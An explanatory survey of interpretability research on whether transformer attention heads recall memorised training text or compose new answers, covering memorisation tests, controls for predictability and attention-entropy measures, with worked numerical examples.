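# Telling attention heads that recall memorised text from heads that compose new answers

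## What attention heads do, and what "recall" and "composition" mean

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. Some of its continuations repeat passages from the training data word for word, while others are answers that no training document contained. Almost all such models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). A small transformer has about a hundred heads, and a mid-sized one has about a thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have tried to sort these heads by whether they help the model recall what it learned or compose something new.

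One reason to classify heads this way is to address privacy and copyright concerns. Production models can recite much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the opening of its first chapter, a case Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) cite in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tries pruning heads as a remedy. Another reason is to judge whether a model reasoned its way to a right answer or repeated it, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for evidence of understanding in the workings of heads and MLP layers. A third is to trace an answer to its source, for which *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) ranks components by how much their output changes when the most relevant sentence is removed from a supplied document. Much of the evidence comes from ablation, which means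 removing or replacing a component's output to see what the model can no longer do.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ the sum of what that layer's heads add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ what its MLP layer adds, then

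$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one component adds available to later layers unless another component deletes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

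An MLP layer transforms the vector at one position and adds the result at that same position, without access to other positions. An attention head reads from the current and earlier positions and writes to the current one. Any information that moves between positions therefore passes through a head.

The head does this in three steps. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, averages the value vectors with attention weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

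$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Suppose a head at the final word of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", 0.1 on each "John" and 0.2 on "When". To get its output, the head multiplies the value vector at each position by that position's attention weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$. If the value vector at "When" is close to zero, the attention on "When" adds almost nothing to the output. Researchers call a position that receives a lot of attention but adds little to the output an attention sink, and it is usually the first token.

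To compute its attention weights, the head multiplies the current position's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each readable position by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs.

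### Where a head reads and what it writes

Two of the four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, decide where the head reads. Elhage and colleagues call this half the QK circuit. The other two, $W_V$ and $W_O$, decide what the head writes once it has read, and they form the OV circuit. (A circuit, in the loose definition of *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is the part of a model that performs some understandable computation.)

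This separation can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head in a one-layer model can attend from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" and raise the scores of "mind" and "bay", which helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But because its OV circuit uses only "keep" to determine which scores to raise, the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

Two heads can therefore read the same place and write different things. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an example in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. Three "Name Mover" heads attend from the last word to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the score of "Mary". To check what these heads write in general, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV matrix, as if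 the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two "Negative Name Mover" heads also attend to names but lower the score of the name they read. With the sign of their OV matrices reversed, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these negative heads on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, report a similar opposition in Pythia, a family of open models with public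 training checkpoints, where some heads raise the score of the repeated name and another lowers it.

Heads can differ in ways other than sign. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports one head in Pythia-2.8b that reads a person's name and writes a sport, and another that reads the same name and writes a country. You could not tell these heads apart from a map of where they attend.

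### Three jobs

**Recall** means producing content stored in the model's weights. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model answers "Italy", a word that is not in the prompt. Reciting the next page of a novel from its opening lines is a longer example of recall. A recall head is an attention head that helps the model produce such content.

**Prompt retrieval** fetches content the user supplied. For example, a long document on other subjects might include one sentence that recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park above every other activity in San Francisco. If the user asks for the best thing to do there, the model has to find and repeat that sentence rather than rely on what it learned about the city in training.

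**Composition** combines pieces into an answer that the model has not stored whole, and a composing head is one that takes part in this. The Mary and John prompt is the standard small example. The right answer, "Mary", can be found by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 heads of seven types. Some detect that "John" is a repeat, others steer attention away from "John", and the Name Movers copy the remaining name.

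Recall and composition overlap. The Mary and John circuit ends by copying a name from the prompt, so composition here includes prompt retrieval. It counts as composition because the circuit first eliminates the other name. Recall also involves combining information. For the Colosseum prompt, Chughtai and colleagues describe heads that attend to "Colosseum" and raise associated words, such as "Italy" and "Rome", alongside heads that attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries. The model answers "Italy" because both types of head raise it. Heads of the first type also raise associated words that don't answer the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball". Since the model always adds up contributions from different heads, the distinction between recall and composition has to be whether the association in the answer was already in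 the weights.

A single prompt can require both recall and composition. To complete "Ines lives in the city where the Colosseum stands. Tom lives in Paris. The one who lives in Italy is", a model must recall where the Colosseum is, find in the prompt where each person lives, and combine these facts to pick the name. A label such as "recall head" describes what a head does on one kind of task, and the same head may do something else on another.

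### The trouble with "retrieval head"

In most of the literature, a "retrieval head" copies text from the prompt rather than recalling it from training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a short "needle" sentence in long, unrelated text and asked models about it, choosing needles the models could not already know. A head scored a hit whenever the token it attended to most was inside the needle and matched the token the model was producing. Heads with hits on at least 10% of the needle's tokens counted as retrieval heads, and only about 3% to 6% of heads in each model qualified.

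Masking these heads cut scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1%. It made little difference when the model answered exam-style questions directly, which Wu and colleagues attribute to knowledge in the MLP layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, masking the heads lowered its scores, because each step had to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) chooses the heads differently and reports the same split. Ablating them ruined retrieval from the prompt but left accuracy on city-and-country facts and simple sums near normal.

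Later work uses "retrieval head" more broadly, but still for heads that draw on the prompt. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that counting literal copies misses heads that help the model paraphrase or reason over a passage. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) separates retrieval heads from induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Even the "Fact-Retrieval Heads" in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) look up the words "True" and "False" in the prompt.

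Other authors use "retrieval" in the opposite sense. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses "parametric knowledge retrieval" to mean answering from the weights. In all but one of the models it covers, the heads used for this differ from those used for understanding a supplied context. A survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, lists "memory heads" under recalling knowledge and "retrieval heads" under reading the prompt. However, its taxonomy puts the heads described by Chughtai and colleagues under reading the prompt, while a worked example puts them under recall. "Prompt-retrieval head" is the safer name for what Wu and colleagues found.

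### Why no head holds a memorised text alone

In the usual account, MLP layers store much of a model's knowledge, while attention heads carry the cue to those layers and move the retrieved answer to the output. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarises work since 2021 that located facts in MLP layers and edited them there.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces single facts through GPT-2 and GPT-J. For "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers add words related to the company to the vector at the end of "Beats Music". The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position. Heads in the upper layers then read the company's vector and write "Apple". When Geva and colleagues cancelled the early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share of related words in the subject's vector fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention instead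 reduced it by less than 30%. At the last position, the heads of at least one layer wrote the final answer as their top word in 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

The heads did more than move a finished answer, since the right word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before they extracted it. Some of the knowledge was also in the heads' own weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the OV weights of at least one head linked the subject to the answer.

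For longer sequences, the most direct test comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained one-layer transformers on random strings of 100 bits and then switched to a fresh set. The models learned the new strings and lost the old ones. Putting the old MLP weights back, while keeping the new attention weights, restored above-chance accuracy on the old strings. The heads supplied the cue, since a simple classifier could identify the current string from their output more than 80% of the time. With attention weights fixed at zero, the models failed to learn the strings at all. This setup is very different from a large model recalling a novel, but using random bits rules out help from grammar or meaning.

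The results are less clear for real text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed memorised sequences from Pythia models by intervening on a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers and in both attention and MLP components. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the trigger for a memorised passage to abstract states spread over many tokens, so the passage has no single position either. If ablating a head stops a recitation, the head may have held part of the text or only carried the cue, and we can't tell which from the ablation alone.

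The transformer architecture also does not seem to require facts to be stored in MLP layers. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) shows that heads can memorise associations with no MLP layers present. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA families, which is the familiar pattern, but early attention contributed more to factual recall in models based on Qwen. The paper's methods did not fully agree, however. Restoring the early attention outputs in a corrupted run helped a great deal, but corrupting them again barely hurt, and only blocking them outright confirmed that they mattered.

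## Preparing texts that are known to be memorised or newly composed

Researchers have to label texts as memorised or new before they can label heads. If many passages in a "memorised" collection are easy to guess, a head that helps with guessing will look like a recall head. A recall head will look like a composing head if the training data contained a paraphrase of a "new" answer.

### When a text counts as memorised

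The standard test gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it continues the text exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it follows some $k$-token opening in the training data and the model, given that opening, produces it by greedy decoding (always taking the highest-scoring next token). If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, use the same $k$ for the lengths of the opening and the continuation, so a text is 32-extractable if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

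A longer opening brings out more memorised text. Carlini and colleagues always asked for the next 50 tokens and varied the length of the opening. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of their test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. (They over-sampled duplicated text, so these are not rates for the training data as a whole.)

Asking for a shorter continuation also enlarges the set, but some of the added texts are lucky guesses. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages and the next 50 for 0.74%. Using Wikipedia entries dated after the end of training, which the model could not have memorised, they estimated false-positive rates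 of 1.84% for 10 tokens and 0.04% for 50. Guessing could therefore account for about a quarter of the 10-token matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) likewise objects to five-word matches, because each extra word makes a chance match much less likely.

Greedy decoding can leave out a text because of a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a 50-token continuation for which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row, then ranked the 37th correct token second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and drifted away from the text. With the right token in place, the model would have ranked all the remaining ones first. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from the 40 highest-scoring tokens at each step, the model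 had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-0.162)^n$$

which passes 90% at 14 tries. On 10,000 emails from the training data, Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% under greedy decoding and up to 9.04% with repeated sampling. Even after a very large number of tries, few emails from outside the training data came out verbatim. Those emails came from a spam collection, though, so they are not a close match for the office emails in the training set.

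Exact matching misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes continuations that are clearly memorised but differ from the original in punctuation and formatting. A model can also continue an opening with another passage from its training data. For text repeated 100 times, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, while 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data.

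Once predictable text is excluded, a long exact match under greedy decoding is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a text was not memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any passage of comparable unseen prose, yet a user could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book verbatim within 100,000 tries. Researchers who build their "non-memorised" group from texts that failed the test may therefore include some memorised texts.

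### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth and colleagues divided the 32-extractable texts of the Pythia models into three groups. Recited texts have at least six copies in the training data; typical examples are software licences, Bible verses and website boilerplate. Reconstructed texts follow a simple pattern, either repeating ("Go Go Go") or counting upwards ("23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3"). Recollected texts are the rest, which have fewer copies and follow neither pattern.

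They set the threshold at six copies because that is where memorised and unmemorised sequences differed most in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The two kinds of sequence hardly differed in perplexity among heavily duplicated texts.

Only recited and recollected texts require the model to have stored their content. A model that has learned to count, for example, can finish a counting sequence it has never seen. Carlini and colleagues measured how common this is by giving their test sequences to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the sequences completed 40%.

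The recollected group is small and hard to interpret. It made up 4.49% of the memorised texts in the smallest Pythia model and 11.34% in the largest, and recited texts were the majority in every model. Many recollected texts are legal or religious passages that probably appear in many places on the web. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has learned small differences in translation or numbering between versions. A low count of exact copies therefore doesn't show that a model has rarely seen the content. The same caution applies to studies such as that of Eichin and colleagues, who follow recited and recollected sequences through Pythia's training.

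### Testing the groups against attention weights

If these groups reflect different mechanisms, the model's attention might differ between them. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. For a 64-token text, each head's attention weights form a 64-by-64 grid, with one cell for each pair of tokens. Dentan and colleagues treated the grids as images and trained convolutional networks, which are designed to find local patterns, to predict which group a text belonged to.

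They first merged the heads in each layer by taking either the maximum or the average weight in each cell, so the network received one grid per layer. They trained the network on 4,000 texts per group and tested it on another 2,000. Using eight versions of the network, three model sizes and three stages of training produced 144,000 test predictions per group. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of a group's texts and rarely puts other texts in that group. They compared 54 ways of dividing the texts and ranked each by the score of its worst group.

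| Division of the texts | Worst group's F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised, recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| Non-memorised, at most 50 copies, code, others | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Non-memorised, reconstructed, others | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| Non-memorised, guessed, recalled | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Dentan and colleagues conclude that the existing taxonomy fits attention poorly, and they propose the last division in the table. They classify a text as guessed if it is 32-extractable and either follows a repeating or counting pattern or scores at least 0.5 on one of two measures of how much wording its halves share. They classify all other extractable texts as recalled. Their abstract attributes recall to heavy duplication, but they do not use the number of copies to classify texts.

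Guessing at random is right 33% of the time with the three-way division, compared with 25% for a four-way one. After correcting for this, Dentan and colleagues still found that the three-way division scored much higher than the best four-way division, 83.6% compared with 63.7%.

The existing taxonomy's main weakness is the recollected group. The network identified 90% of reconstructed texts but only 67% of recollected ones, and it mistook 18% of the recollected texts for reconstructed and 9% for recited. Dentan and colleagues take this as a sign that memorising a text from a few exposures is not a separate mechanism. However, the group is defined as "everything else", so it may be hard to recognise simply because it is mixed. The existing taxonomy also has a higher average score than the four-way division that beats it on the worst group. The evidence for separating predictable texts from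 the rest is stronger than the evidence for any particular rule for doing so, because the older pattern rule does almost as well as the new one on the worst group and slightly better on average.

Dentan and colleagues also traced which attention weights the networks relied on. For guessed texts, the networks relied mostly on weights in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6, where diagonal stripes link the continuation to similar wording in the opening. For recalled texts, they relied on the top layers, where tokens attend to the few tokens just before them. For non-memorised texts, they relied more on the middle layers.

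These results do not show what individual heads do, because merging the heads in each layer hides which one produced a pattern. They also show what helps a separate network classify the text, which may not be what Pythia needs to produce it. Repeated wording tends to produce diagonal stripes whether or not the model has memorised the text, and the definition of "guessed" favours text with repeated wording. Dentan and colleagues did not ablate attention weights and tested only the Pythia family.

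### Showing that an answer is new

For composed text, researchers need evidence that the answer was not already in the training data. The most direct check is to search that data, which must be public. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checks whether word sequences in the outputs of OLMo and Pythia occur in their training data, and also scores the quality of the outputs. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) also measures novelty by searching the OLMo training data for matching sequences.

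Failing to find a text in the training data does not prove that the text is new. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly. They deleted those sequences from the training data and trained again, but the new models still completed about 40% of them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted passages that partly matched a sequence, the figure fell to about 1%. The surviving completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and simple patterns such as counting.

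Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates are effectively training text, so completing them is still memorisation. Either way, a search for exact matches is too narrow to show that an answer was composed.

Paraphrases get past even a search for near matches. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compare meanings. They convert an output $y$ and each document $d$ in the training corpus $\mathcal{C}$ into vectors $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(d)$ that represent their content, and define novelty as the distance to the nearest document:

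$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\bigr)$$

They retrieve 100 candidate passages, compare them more closely with the output, and divide the similarity by that of human writing from outside the training data. Nonsense would also score as novel, so on mathematics and question-answering tests they count only correct answers. The method can also score a newly composed answer as unoriginal. A sum with new numbers may closely resemble thousands of worked sums in the training data, yet the model still has to calculate the answer.

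Invented facts and languages make it largely unnecessary to search the training data. For example, a prompt can state that in a made-up language "toma" means "river" and the ending "-ki" marks the plural, then ask for the word for "rivers". The answer, "tomaki", is very unlikely to be in the training data with that meaning. Linguistics-olympiad puzzles do the same with real but little-known languages, although past puzzles and their solutions may be online.

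A model can still copy its answer when the text is newly invented. If the prompt states the answer, the model only needs to retrieve it from there, and the same is true of prompts that contradict a stored fact. The model may also guess the rule because the invented language works like a real one.

Held-out combinations give the researcher more control. A model might train on 47 + 37 and 48 + 38 but never on 47 + 38. It can't have memorised that sum, but it could still reach 85 by interpolating between the neighbouring answers, 84 and 86, without adding the digits. With facts, separate associations might together produce the right answer, as with the heads that raise the score for "Italy" in the Colosseum prompt. The method also requires control over the training data, which researchers rarely have for large models.

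### Separating memory from predictability

A researcher might compare each head's activity on extractable texts with its activity on ordinary text. These two sets differ both in how much of the text the model has memorised and in how predictable the text is. The grid below separates memorisation from predictability. The locker example is invented, and the other three are from Dentan and colleagues.

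| | Hard to predict from the opening | Predictable from the opening |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts as memorised (32-extractable)** | "News reports are focusing on the Germanwings pilot's possible depression" (783 copies) | Drawing code that joins R23 to Y3, R24 to Y4, then R25 to Y5 (2 copies) |
| **Not memorised** | "relationships can be divided into a whole range of modalities" (2 copies) | "Locker 4107 opens with key 5107. Locker 4108 opens with key 5108." |

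A head that only continues patterns might have an activity of 0.8 on patterned text and 0.2 on all other text, whether or not the model has memorised it. If half of the extractable texts and 5% of ordinary texts are patterned, the head averages 0.5 on extractable text and 0.23 on ordinary text. It therefore looks like a recall head, even though its activity is the same in both rows of each column. To find recall heads, the researcher should compare the two texts in the left column, which are both hard to predict.

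To match memorised texts with new ones, a researcher can compare how well a similar model predicts them, provided that model has not trained on them. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 for this. The model under study is unsuitable because memorising a text makes it easy for that model to predict.

Another control is text from after the end of training. Cooper and colleagues choose unseen passages with the same source, format and length as the training passages, and score both in the same way. For a training passage $s$ and $N$ unseen passages $W_1, \dots, W_N$, they calculate

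$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{the number of } W_i \text{ scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

If 9 of 999 unseen passages score $s$ or higher, then $\hat p(s)$ is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. A low value means predictability alone is unlikely to explain the score. Comparing seen and unseen passages also helps detect copying from the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues told a model to repeat a passage from the prompt, it succeeded equally often with both kinds.

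However, new text can contain old text. When Cooper and colleagues matched *The Hunger Games* with a later book by the same author, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, they had to remove the later book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven".

Some continuations are likely after almost any opening. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, filter these out by dividing the probability of a continuation $s$ after its own opening $p$ by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data:

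$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

The ratio is 3.0 for a passage ending in the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski, and 1,560 for one ending in the name of a computer power supply, the "Corsair Gold AX850". In the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would otherwise count as memorised failed this test. Names only four tokens long failed most often.

The ratio does not remove every predictable text. The next line of the locker list is likely after the lines before it and very unlikely after a random opening, so the list would be wrongly classed as memorised. Researchers need to remove such patterned texts separately.

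The cleanest control keeps the text the same and varies whether the model was trained on it. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference in performance on a text between models trained with and without it. Measuring it takes a lot of compute because each text needs its own retrained model. Tiwari and colleagues measured it for 50 short passages with a small GPT-2 model and found a correlation of 0.71 with their ratio, which takes less compute.

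They also planted made-up sentences in the training data, such as "Quantum doughnuts might not exist, but theoretical bakers remain hopeful", and varied the number of exact copies from 0 to 60. With planted text, the researcher knows exactly how often the model has seen each sentence.

In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) train sets of models that differ only in a setting that encourages memorisation. Raising this setting improves accuracy on training examples and leaves accuracy on unseen examples stable. A researcher could use such models to see how attention changes as memorisation increases, but would first have to check that a given head has the same function in each model.

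## Measuring how narrowly a head attends: attention entropy

Once researchers have comparable sets of memorised and new texts, they can measure the heads. The easiest property to measure is how widely a head spreads its attention, because this requires only the attention weights from a single pass of the text through the model. The standard measure is attention entropy, which is low when a head attends to few positions and high when it attends to many. Some researchers take low entropy as a sign of recall and high entropy as a sign of reasoning. However, the result depends on how they handle text length, attention sinks and averaging, and a different choice can make the same head appear broad instead of narrow.

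### From attention weights to one number

The raw entropy of a head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ at position $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

where weights of zero add nothing. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. If a head can read four tokens and its weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, then

$$H = -(0.97 \ln 0.97 + 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01) = 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17 \text{ nats}$$

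Four equal weights give $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four tokens. The exponential $e^H$ converts entropy into an effective number of tokens. The head with one weight of 0.97 and three of 0.01 effectively attends to 1.2 tokens, and the head with equal weights attends to 4.

Every position in a text has its own row of weights, so a researcher has to combine many rows into one score per head. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* averages over all positions and texts. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last position, where the model predicts the next token from the whole text. Averaging over all positions includes early ones, which have few tokens to attend to. The entropy at the first token is always zero, and at the fourth it cannot exceed 1.39 nats. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore has a lower average entropy on short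 texts than on long ones.

To correct for length, Chen and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of visible positions $N_i$:

$$H_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{H_i}{\ln N_i}$$

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1, but it falls as the text grows even if the head still reads the same number of tokens. A head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any length, but its normalised entropy is 0.33 if it can read 8 positions and 0.10 if it can read 1,000. Raw entropy is therefore the better guide to how many tokens a head reads, and normalised entropy to how selective it is given what it could read. Researchers can avoid the choice by comparing texts of the same length.

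Other variants leave some positions out. The researcher picks a set $S$ of positions, rescales the weights in it so that they sum to one, and calculates the entropy of those:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{j' \in S} A_{ij'}}, \qquad H_i^{S} = -\sum_{j \in S} \tilde A_{ij} \ln \tilde A_{ij}$$

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two variants of this kind. Top-$k$ entropy keeps only the $k$ largest weights, which stops many tiny weights from inflating the score. If a head puts 0.5 and 0.3 of its attention on two tokens and spreads the remaining 0.2 over 98 others, its raw entropy is 1.95 nats and its top-2 entropy is 0.66.

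Fixed-position entropy keeps only the first 256 visible positions, so its maximum stops growing once a text is longer than 256 tokens. It can be badly misleading for a head that attends to recent text. For example, a head late in a long document might put 0.99 of its attention on the previous token and spread the other 0.01 evenly over the first 256. Its raw entropy would be 0.11 nats, but its fixed-position entropy would be 5.55 nats, the maximum.

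A saturation count is the number of rows in which the largest weight exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95 in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. It ignores most of the distribution. Two heads can have nearly the same average entropy but very different saturation counts. For example, a head that attends to a single token in half its rows and to 50 tokens equally in the other half averages 1.96 nats, while a head that attends to seven tokens equally in every row averages 1.95. Half of the first head's rows are saturated, compared with none of the second's.

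### Sinks and averages

The largest distortion comes from attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others. Its normalised entropy is 0.17, so it looks narrow. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, nearly everything the head writes comes from the other 99 tokens. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights gives a normalised entropy of 1.0, the score of a perfectly broad head.

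| Attention pattern | Positions counted | Raw entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on one token, 0.01 on each of three | 4 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 4 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Even split over two tokens | 8 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Even split over two tokens | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 on the first token, the rest spread evenly | 100 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same head without the first token | 99 | 4.60 | 1.00 |

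Leaving out the first token does not always remove the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with a fixed mask token inserted at a chosen position. The mask token became the sink when it was near the start of the text, but the first token was the sink when the mask token was more than about 16 tokens in. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of a learnable sink, an extra parameter that can absorb surplus attention. Some heads put most of their surplus there, but others continued to put it on the first token.

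*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recommends using entropy to find attention sinks because it falls almost to zero whenever attention collapses onto one position, wherever that position is. A very low score can therefore indicate either a sink or precise recall.

Averaging heads' attention weights before calculating entropy can make the heads seem to attend more broadly than they do. Suppose one head always attends to token 3 and another always attends to token 7. Each has an entropy of 0, but averaging their weights first gives an even split over two tokens and an entropy of 0.69 nats, which describes neither head. Averaging first gives a higher result than averaging the heads' separate entropies whenever their weights differ, and the same result when they match.

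Li and colleagues average all the heads in a layer before scoring, so their scores describe layers. They use these scores to sort the tokens a model generates, not to label heads. In *Counting on Thinking*, a study of how models count letters, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) avoid mixing unrelated heads. They use separate conversations to select heads that respond to the letters, then rescale each head's attention over the letters alone.

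### Why recall might be narrow and composition broad

A head's output is a blend of the value vectors at the positions it attends to, multiplied by $W_O$. When nearly all its attention is on one position, the blend is almost exactly that position's value vector. An unblended signal should help a model recite a text, because recitation requires the right token at every step. Composing an answer requires several pieces of information. To work out whether Ines or Tom lives in Italy, for example, a model has to connect two people with two places, and a head that did this alone would have to attend to all four.

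Some evidence fits this reasoning. *AttenMIA* (2026), which presents a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, reports that attention is further from uniform on training texts than on unseen ones. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) compared individual heads and found that those associated more with recall tasks attended narrowly, while those associated more with reasoning tasks attended broadly.

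*Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) is usually cited as theoretical support for the idea that recall heads attend narrowly, but it supports this less than it seems to. In its proof, each head stores its own set of examples and is saturated on all the others, meaning that it puts almost all its attention on one token. In an experiment with small attention models trained on randomly labelled examples, a model with four heads could memorise about 550 examples perfectly, and one with eight heads about 1,300. Many heads were saturated on most examples, with more than 0.99 of their attention on one token, but almost every example had at least one unsaturated head. If trained models work like the proof, the head that stores an example is one that is *not* saturated on it.

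Heads that compose answers do not have to attend broadly either, because a model can divide the work among several narrow heads. The Name Movers in the Mary and John circuit, for example, attend mostly to a single name. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) describes a more direct counterexample, in which GPT-2 had to find the $k$-th smallest number in a list. The researchers measured attention entropy both by the size of the numbers a head attended to and by their position in the list. A head that always attends to the smallest number, wherever it appears, would be narrow by size but not by position.

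They then pruned heads in order of entropy, starting with the lowest. Heads that were narrow by size were essential to the reasoning task, but pruning the 40% of heads that were narrowest by position barely changed accuracy. Ordinary attention entropy is calculated over positions, so it would not have identified the essential heads.

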